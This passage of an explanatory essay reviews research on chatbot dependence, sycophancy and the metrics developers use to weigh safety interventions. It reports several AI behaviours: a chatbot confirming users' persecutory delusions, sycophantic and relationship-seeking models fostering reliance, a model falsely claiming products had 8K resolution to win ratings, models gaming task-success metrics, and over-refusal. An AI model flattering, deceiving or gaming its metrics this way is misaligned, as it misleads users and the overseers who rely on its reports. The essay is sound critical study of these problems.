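The third user is a patient who practices skills between therapy sessions, such as questioning an anxious thought before acting on it. The classification rules in *Who's in Charge?* are inconsistent about people like her. Under these rules, extended therapeutic use isn't dependence if the person has other support and functions normally. Yet one example of moderate dependence is a person with chronic anxiety who turns to the AI three or four times a week, sees a therapist monthly and has a supportive partner. When the AI is unavailable, this person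 texts the partner or does breathing exercises, which is harder but works.

The useful measurements for the patient are her symptoms and whether she can use the skills on her own. If the therapy works, she should eventually need less practice and will visit less often. A team that used retention as its counterweight would record her recovery as a loss, and might reject a change that helped patients recover sooner.

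### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. A small model screened out clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

The study is about "situational disempowerment", which covers more than dependence. A person is disempowered in this sense if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or if their value judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. Opus rated each conversation's potential to cause each of these three problems.

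| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | AI leaves a minor error uncorrected | AI validates a questionable belief | AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | User occasionally asks for its opinion on values | User regularly lets it decide what is right | User systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Distorted actions | User asks for direction on minor decisions | User regularly delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

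The most common severe rating was for the potential to distort users' beliefs, which the researchers call reality distortion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. In the worst cases, users believed that someone was persecuting them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

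About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The rate was roughly 5% for health and wellness, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. The 8% figure is about a hundred times the 0.076% figure partly because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion, so it doesn't mean that 8% of people who ask about relationships receive support for a delusion.

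The 8% depends heavily on the boundary between mild and moderate, which the published check on the ratings tests only weakly. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The researchers also warn against treating their rates as precise.

They also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including dependence and vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. They analyzed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe dependence, and roughly a quarter came from users whose other support had collapsed. Most of the rest came from users who had some human support and used the AI to fill the gaps, so the lonely man is not the typical dependent user in this data.

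### Why potential is not proven harm

Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but a good doctor doesn't disempower the patient. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to write a breakup message has delegated an important action, but they haven't been disempowered if the message expresses what they feel. A transcript rarely shows what the user values or what happened after they sent the message.

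The researchers therefore looked separately for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgments in this sample.

They consider these figures a probable lower bound because people who come to regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the rating model may also have flagged some conversations wrongly. Wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%. The model also had to decide from the transcript alone whether a belief was false, which is easy when someone claims to be a prophet and hard when someone claims that a colleague is lying.

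The study can't show whether disempowered users come back more often, because it analyzed each conversation in isolation. It also can't distinguish a user who has asked for help with one difficult message from one who has asked every day for a year, unless the user mentions the earlier requests.

### Approval of the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using more than 500,000 Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't simply that people who ask about relationships rate more generously than people who ask for help with code.

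Users also gave above-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had adopted a false belief, presumably without knowing it was false. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments were rated well below average, but that follows almost by definition, since the model that classified the conversations usually had to find regret before it counted such a case. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply, so they don't prove that the risky behavior itself earned the approval. Still, a team that used thumbs-up ratings as its counterweight should expect an intervention against this behavior to look bad on that metric.

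To find out whether training would encourage the behavior, the researchers tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then measured how often the reply that the preference model scored highest was disempowering, as the number of candidate replies increased. Shapira and colleagues used the same method to study sycophancy.

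Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. So the preference model didn't favor disempowering replies, as users' thumbs-up ratings did, but it didn't protect against them either. A flat average can hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found. The grader was also noisy, sometimes giving different verdicts on the same advice because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". The researchers therefore caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

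### When people want more of what they enjoy less

Only an experiment that follows people over time can show whether a chatbot's behavior makes them dependent. Kirk and colleagues ran one with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting closer to the user.

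The table shows the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The first six measures use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
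| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

A team using engagingness or intended return as its counterweight would choose a relationship-seeking version, even though it was no more helpful than the others and had no measurable benefit for people's health. Its advantage in engagingness also shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew. This is probably the best experimental evidence that people can become more eager to return without a matching benefit.

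It is weaker evidence of dependence in individuals. Kirk and colleagues sorted all participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. They report that 23.0% showed signs of forming a dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. But wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends had been unrelated, about 28% would have fallen into the "dependency" group by chance. The study measured wanting by how sad participants were when conversations ended, and this sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

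The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fell into the dependency group. This result is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which makes it suggestive but not overwhelming. Someone in the dependency group may also have been able to cope without the chatbot, since the classification doesn't measure that.

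The researchers also randomly assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal topics and others to discuss British politics. Reliance was 8.6 points higher with emotional topics, a larger effect than the chatbot's personality had. People who discussed emotional topics also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. A company that took users' return for emotional conversations as a sign that the conversations were helping would have been wrong about the average person in this experiment.

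### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In a three-week study of chatbot sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how the chatbots affected people's social lives. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot.

People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating their satisfaction 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one (0.20 SD). The gap between how well they felt understood by the chatbot and by people had almost closed, which may explain their lower satisfaction.

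These effects are small, and the null results are just as relevant to dependence. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others (a difference of 0.03 SD), felt about as well understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility. The chatbot changed how people felt about their relationships, but there was no sign that it displaced those relationships, though three weeks may be too short for someone to drift away from a friend.

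The title *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* combines results from two experiments. Only the drop in satisfaction comes from the three-week study. The extra effort comes from the single-conversation experiment, in which 592 people predicted how hard it would be to make a friend, partner or relative understand their situation. The sycophantic chatbot raised expected effort by 0.18 SD, but the experiment didn't measure how conversations with real people went.

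Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the effects were stronger in people like the lonely man, and found that having a weaker social network did not significantly change the main effects. They therefore see the problem as a small shift in many ordinary users, not only a danger to isolated ones. But their participants were volunteers on a research platform with a set number of conversations to complete, so we can infer little from the study about someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot for five hours a day.

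### What heavy use does and doesn't show

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an early study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness or affection toward the chatbot. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, while a small number triggered some classifiers in more than half. When the researchers followed users over time, emotional use mostly stayed flat or declined, though it grew for a minority. Frequent return visits therefore didn't usually mean a deepening emotional attachment.

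The same collaboration ran a 28-day randomized trial. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, either in text or with an engaging or more distant voice. Each day, some were given a personal topic, such as a treasured memory, some were given a practical topic, such as budgeting, and the rest could discuss anything. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

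The main result in the revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is that neither the type of chatbot nor the type of conversation had significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The earlier summary by Phang and colleagues sounds different because it reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users "when controlling for usage duration". But people chose how long to use the chatbot after being assigned to a group, so this adjustment can undo the benefit of randomization. If an engaging voice keeps lonely people talking longer, for example, then voice and text users who spent the same amount of time are no longer similar groups.

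The correlation between loneliness and heavy use has the same difficulty. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or something else, such as a breakup, may cause both. Phang and colleagues found that people who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations, which is consistent with loneliness coming first, at least for some. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a similar link between sustained AI companionship and lower well-being through less human interaction. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites evidence that people with smaller offline networks are more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship. A company can't determine from any of these correlations whether changing its chatbot would help these users.

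The null result doesn't settle the matter either. With about 330 people for each type of chatbot, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 SD or more. The effects Ibrahim and colleagues found were about that size, so this trial could easily have missed similar ones. The researchers also first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so any that developed before then would not appear as a change.

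Every group used ChatGPT, so nobody can say how the participants would have fared without it. On average, they ended the month less lonely but spent less time with others. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. If people who disliked the chatbot or felt worse were more likely to leave, the results describe the ones who kept coming back, much as a company's data on retained users would.

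### The state lawsuits and the subpoena

Several lawsuits now involve the question of what return visits mean. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children.

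The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Bernard and Hendrix note that this closely resembles earlier claims against social media companies. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes the flattery as an unintended result of several changes.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response, in which the company said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and pointed to parental controls and break reminders. It also said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The quoted remarks don't address whether OpenAI used sycophancy to bring people back, but a company interested only in maximizing use would have little reason to remind people to take a break.

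Investigators may already have records that bear on this. In June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 attorneys general. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), the subpoena demands records on user engagement and retention, the treatment of minors and seniors, and model sycophancy, among other subjects. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively.

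Internal test results could show whether sycophantic versions brought people back more often and whether OpenAI released them for that reason. The New York Times report on HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, supports the claim that return visits influenced a launch, but it doesn't show that OpenAI set out to flatter people or that users became dependent. The programmer and the patient would raise the return rate as much as the lonely man. Investigators would need evidence about what happened to the people who returned, such as complaints during outages or research in which OpenAI asked users about their lives away from the chatbot.

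## What could be measured instead of engagement

A developer who stops treating return visits as proof of value still has to measure what users lose from a safety intervention. Engagement is hard to replace because most alternatives are slower, noisier or easier to manipulate.

### The case for engagement metrics

Engagement metrics record what people do without asking them questions. The data are already in the company's logs, and there are enough of them to detect small changes, which is rarely true of surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with participants from seven major online platforms. According to an internal Facebook document cited in the paper, measures of user sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

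A drop in engagement is also hard for a developer to dismiss. A safety team that believes in its filter can blame a bad grade on the rubric or the graders, but it will struggle to explain away 5% of users leaving. And counting visits lets adults decide what is worth their time, even when they enjoy a chatbot for reasons a researcher finds shallow.

The argument that matters most for safety is that a safe model protects no one if people abandon it. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests, and an intervention halves that to 1%. If the people making those requests can switch to a rival that gives harmful answers to 20% of them, the intervention does more harm than good once about 5% of them leave. (These numbers are invented.)

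### Whether restrictive models lose users

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated how refusal policies affect market shares. They used votes from LMArena (now Arena) to fit a discrete choice model, which infers how much people value each option from the choices they make. In their model, people decide whether to make a safe or risky request and which language model would give the best response, allowing for the chance that it refuses.

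Proprietary models refused more than open-source ones but still held larger market shares because their answers were better. Their refusals did let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. So the study supports the claim that users move to less restrictive models for risky requests, but not that they do so across the whole market. It also doesn't rule out that the proprietary models would have had even larger shares if they had refused less.

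The shares are weak evidence about how many people would switch, because they are estimated from votes between unnamed models and nobody in the data had to cancel a subscription.

If people do switch mainly for risky requests, overall engagement is a poor way to detect it. Say a strict model gets 70% of ordinary requests but only 20% of risky ones, and 3% of all requests are risky. Its overall share is 68.5%, which is 1.5 points lower than if it also got 70% of the risky requests. A team worried about displacement would have to look at risky requests separately. It would also have to ask who is leaving, because a nurse asking about overdoses and a poisoner both count as lost users.

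Requiring every model to follow the same policy would leave people with fewer alternatives, but Kireyev and Vitorino found that such a requirement could increase market concentration in favor of proprietary models. No single developer's counterweight metric would reflect that drawback.

### What social media platforms learned

Social media companies have compared engagement with other signals for much longer than chatbot companies have. Their results give some reason to doubt that people's behavior reflects what they want.

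Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected tweets for 806 Twitter users. Half were tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown first, and half were the latest from accounts the person followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked the political tweets it picked less (by 0.18). Those political tweets were also much angrier.

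The researchers then re-ranked the same tweets by what people said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan. But most of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking users what they want can correct for their impulses, but it doesn't account for the interests of the people they dislike.

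Cunningham and colleagues report two cases in which short-term results were misleading even as a guide to engagement. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than a comparison group's after three months. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls. Those users were more active after a month and less active after two years. Experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically last one or two weeks, so the trashy videos and the weaker controls would have looked better.

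The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to chatbots. A chatbot writes a reply to a particular request instead of choosing among posts that other people wrote, as a feed does. Continuing a chat also takes more effort than lingering on an infuriating post, because the user has to type another message. Finally, a feed can give a post one quality score for all readers, but a chatbot reply that is good for one user may be bad for another.

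The warning about short tests should carry over better to chatbots, because it depends only on people taking time to tire of something. Platforms deal with this by keeping a small group on the old version for months, and a chatbot company could do the same. But a longer test could still reward subtle agreement, which users may never tire of.

### Task success

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. By this standard, the break reminders it introduced the same day do no harm if users still finish what they were doing. But OpenAI also said it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It did not explain how it measures whether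 people did what they came for.

Measuring task success requires knowing the user's goal and what happened afterward. For code, a developer can run tests. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, defined it for a shopping assistant. A customer who needs a certain feature scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an item without it. Otherwise the score is

lowest price of a suitable item ÷ price paid

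so someone who pays $1,000 when a suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8.

In ordinary products the outcome is harder to observe. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined about 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant for manual tasks. People who completed their task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5, which suggests that completion matters to users. But no single feature of the conversations was strongly correlated with ratings, so a company can't rely on one signal from its logs to measure success.

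The easiest way to game task success would be to count every ended conversation as a finished task. A model trained on that would learn to say goodbye, as Meta's did. A team could also leave out requests the model refused, or let an LLM judge success from the transcript, which may teach the model to announce that the problem is solved. To prevent this, the team would have to count every harmless request, leaving out harmful ones as with win rate, and check a sample of outcomes outside the chat.

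If task success were the metric, interventions that leave harmless requests alone would score well, and those that change the subject would score poorly. Interventions against false agreement would also score well wherever a wrong answer makes the task fail. Task success is a suitable measure for the patient practicing therapy skills, whose task is to manage without help, but not for the lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening, because he has no task to finish.

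### Ratings after the outcome is known

People can also rate a reply after they have acted on it. Liang and colleagues explain that this should help because someone who rates advice immediately is rating the outcome they expect, and the chatbot has just influenced that expectation. The chatbot can therefore earn a high rating by giving good advice or by making bad advice sound good. Making bad advice sound good mostly stops working once the person knows the outcome.

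An experiment with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios compared two versions of a small Llama model, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Another language model played the customer during training. Participants asked about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

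| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Task success, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A team that used immediate ratings as its counterweight would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that misled customers and one that didn't. In one example, the model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

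This is close to the best case for delayed ratings, because whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear-cut fact, and participants learned it within minutes. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried delayed ratings in everyday use. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate chatbot conversations on topics such as travel and homework. When a related email later appeared in their Gmail, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

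Participants rated 71 of the 182 conversations twice. They changed their trust rating 40 times, lowering it in 32 cases. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Trust was one of five measures tested, and its change was barely significant (p = 0.045), so it could be due to chance. The study mainly shows that such data can be collected but that doing so is awkward. The extension missed conversations on phones, and the repeated questions influenced the opinions they were meant to measure, making one participant more critical of the chatbot's praise.

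Delayed ratings also fail when users never learn the truth. Someone told they were right to stop speaking to their sister, for example, may never learn whether that was so. Some users do have second thoughts. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, some wrote "it wasn't me" about messages that Claude had drafted. But users who stop using a chatbot because of such doubts are unlikely to answer its survey.

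A developer could game delayed ratings by surveying only active users, or by asking before users have had time to be disappointed. If the measure is regret, a chatbot could also score well by discouraging users from acting at all, since people can't return a product they never bought. If used honestly, delayed ratings would favor interventions that make a chatbot admit uncertainty or deliver bad news, even though doing so tends to lower immediate ratings.

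### Well-being and autonomy

*Position* goes further and calls on every provider to build a mode that aims at users' long-term well-being, make it easy to get, and let people choose whether to turn it on. It proposes follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation and established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

The questionnaires are well tested, but their scores barely change when a product does. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to social media ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations in one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after a major change to the feed. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found no measurable effect on emotional health either.

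A company would need about 6,300 responses from each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. If 2% of users answered, it would have to survey over 300,000 people in each group. The largest companies could do that occasionally, but not for every release. Narrower questions work better. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, although general well-being didn't change.

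*Position* also suggests easier measures that a grader can apply to each reply, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective, or keeps emotional support separate from endorsement. Two recent benchmarks grade replies in a similar way. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses language models to simulate users and grade six behaviors that support a person's agency. It found low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, so a single autonomy score would have hidden their main weakness. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models did worst on judgment and autonomy, such as giving people the context to decide for themselves instead of telling them what to do.

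These benchmarks measure replies, and nobody has yet shown that a better score leads to better lives for users. They would also be easy to game. OpenAI said in its 2025 statement that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. That seems right for a breakup, but a model trained to score well on autonomy might also withhold a direct answer from someone who wants a packing list.

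Autonomy is also hard to track over time. In conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users, or the kind of person who leaves a rating had changed. To use such a measure, a company would need a random sample of conversations.

With those precautions, autonomy measures would favor interventions that reduce flattery, scripted personal messages and appeals to stay. They would also count against some blunt refusals, because a person who gets no information can't decide for themselves.

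### Judges with a veto

None of these measures protects people outside the conversation. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method meant to take them into account. When a user describes a conflict, a frozen copy of the model names three other people whom the advice could affect. The model being trained writes ten candidate replies. The copy then plays the user and each of those three people, and decides whether each would accept or veto each reply's stance. Training favors replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

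A veto prevents a delighted user from outweighing an injured friend, which could happen with an average score. Training cut how often the model sided with posters whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, from 75.0% to 34.1%. It also made the model more likely to blame posters who had done nothing wrong. The people with the veto were simulated, so they may be stereotypes, and the study didn't test how real users responded.

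Human experts could have a similar veto before a release. They would need to read whole conversations and judge whether the replies are acceptable for people in a particular situation, such as a user showing signs of mania. OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 90 physicians on grading rubrics for such conversations and was setting up an advisory group, but it didn't say that the physicians or the group could stop a launch.

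There is some evidence that outside judges are consistent, though those judges weren't clinicians. In the study of manual tasks, three annotators read 100 conversations and estimated how satisfied the user had been. They agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users themselves (0.24). This disagreement with users makes experts useful for catching flattery, which users tend to like, but a poor substitute for asking people whether they got what they needed.

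A company could weaken an expert veto by choosing agreeable experts, showing them selected transcripts, or asking for their view the night before launch. The experts are also biased toward using the veto, because people will blame them for a disaster they approved but not for the many useful answers they blocked. Requiring written reasons and publishing how often they use the veto would limit both problems.

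An expert veto favors interventions against faults that are severe or that nobody yet knows how to measure. It would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update, because some testers had sensed that update's faults. It wouldn't catch a small rise in a rare problem, because detecting one requires far more conversations than a panel can read.

### Who decides what is good for users

Most of these alternatives require someone, often a company, to decide what counts as a good outcome. A man who enjoys an agreeable AI companion may understand perfectly well what it is. If the company makes it more challenging to raise his well-being score, it is overruling an adult's choice about how to spend his evenings. Engagement metrics at least seem to avoid this problem.

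*Position* argues that people should choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any pushback in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. The paper concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people.

Defaults may strongly influence users' choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on an option to hide like counts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. An opt-in well-being mode might therefore reach very few people, and perhaps not those who most need it. But the same figures also weaken the objection, because they show that a company's default shapes what people do even when the company claims only to follow their choices.

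A better reply to the objection is that several of the measures use the user's own standards. Delayed ratings record whether the user still thinks the advice was good, and task success measures whether they got what they wanted, so neither requires a theory of the good life. The objection is also weak when the harm falls on somebody else, such as the target of a scam.

The objection that measuring well-being is paternalistic remains strong against a general well-being score that can override what competent adults say they want, both now and later. A company could instead treat a fall in well-being as a reason to investigate, and offer people a different mode without imposing it.

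### What to report

Since every counterweight misses something, developers should report several. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), long waits for an answer made users less likely to keep asking questions but had no detectable effect on their votes. A team with a slow safety filter could therefore truthfully report an unchanged win rate without revealing that more users were giving up.

More metrics also mean more chances for a good intervention to fail by accident. An intervention with no real downside that has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests will pass all of them only 33% of the time. Developers should therefore name the metrics they will use to decide whether to accept an intervention, and collect enough data for all of them.

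Teams should also set the margin and the length of the test before seeing any results. Otherwise they can choose a margin that their favored version meets, or stop the test while the results look good. Publishing the confidence interval beside the margin keeps teams from concluding that there was no negative effect when the test was too small to detect one.

An average over all traffic can hide a large loss for a few people, as with the filter that rarely fired in early chatbot research. Developers should report how often the intervention fires, what users lose when it does, and how often independent reviewers judge it justified. The first two measures show how large the loss is and who bears it, and the third shows how much of it was a mistake.

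Finally, the harm metrics should include a measure of sycophancy. Without one, an evaluation of an intervention against flattery would show only its downsides. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report excessive criticism alongside sycophancy, which helps catch a model that simply blames everyone. One of their tests gives the model both sides' accounts of the same dispute. The share of disputes in which the model told both narrators they were in the right fell from 62.9% to 26.6%.

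Even a good sycophancy measure can mislead readers who don't know what it leaves out. When users stated an intention to do something harmful, the new training cut the endorsement rate from 34.4% to 3.4%. But that rate covers only replies that took an explicit stance. One of the models took a stance in 15.7% of cases before training and 85.5% after. If the endorsement rates hold for that model, its endorsements fell from about 5.4% of all replies to 2.9%. That is much less than a tenfold drop, but it is still an improvement, and the model also challenged harmful plans far more often.

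*Position* also recommends that providers disclose what each mode is optimized for and rerun the same tests after every major update. Rerunning the same tests would prevent a company from dropping one when the results get worse, or from being suspected of doing so.
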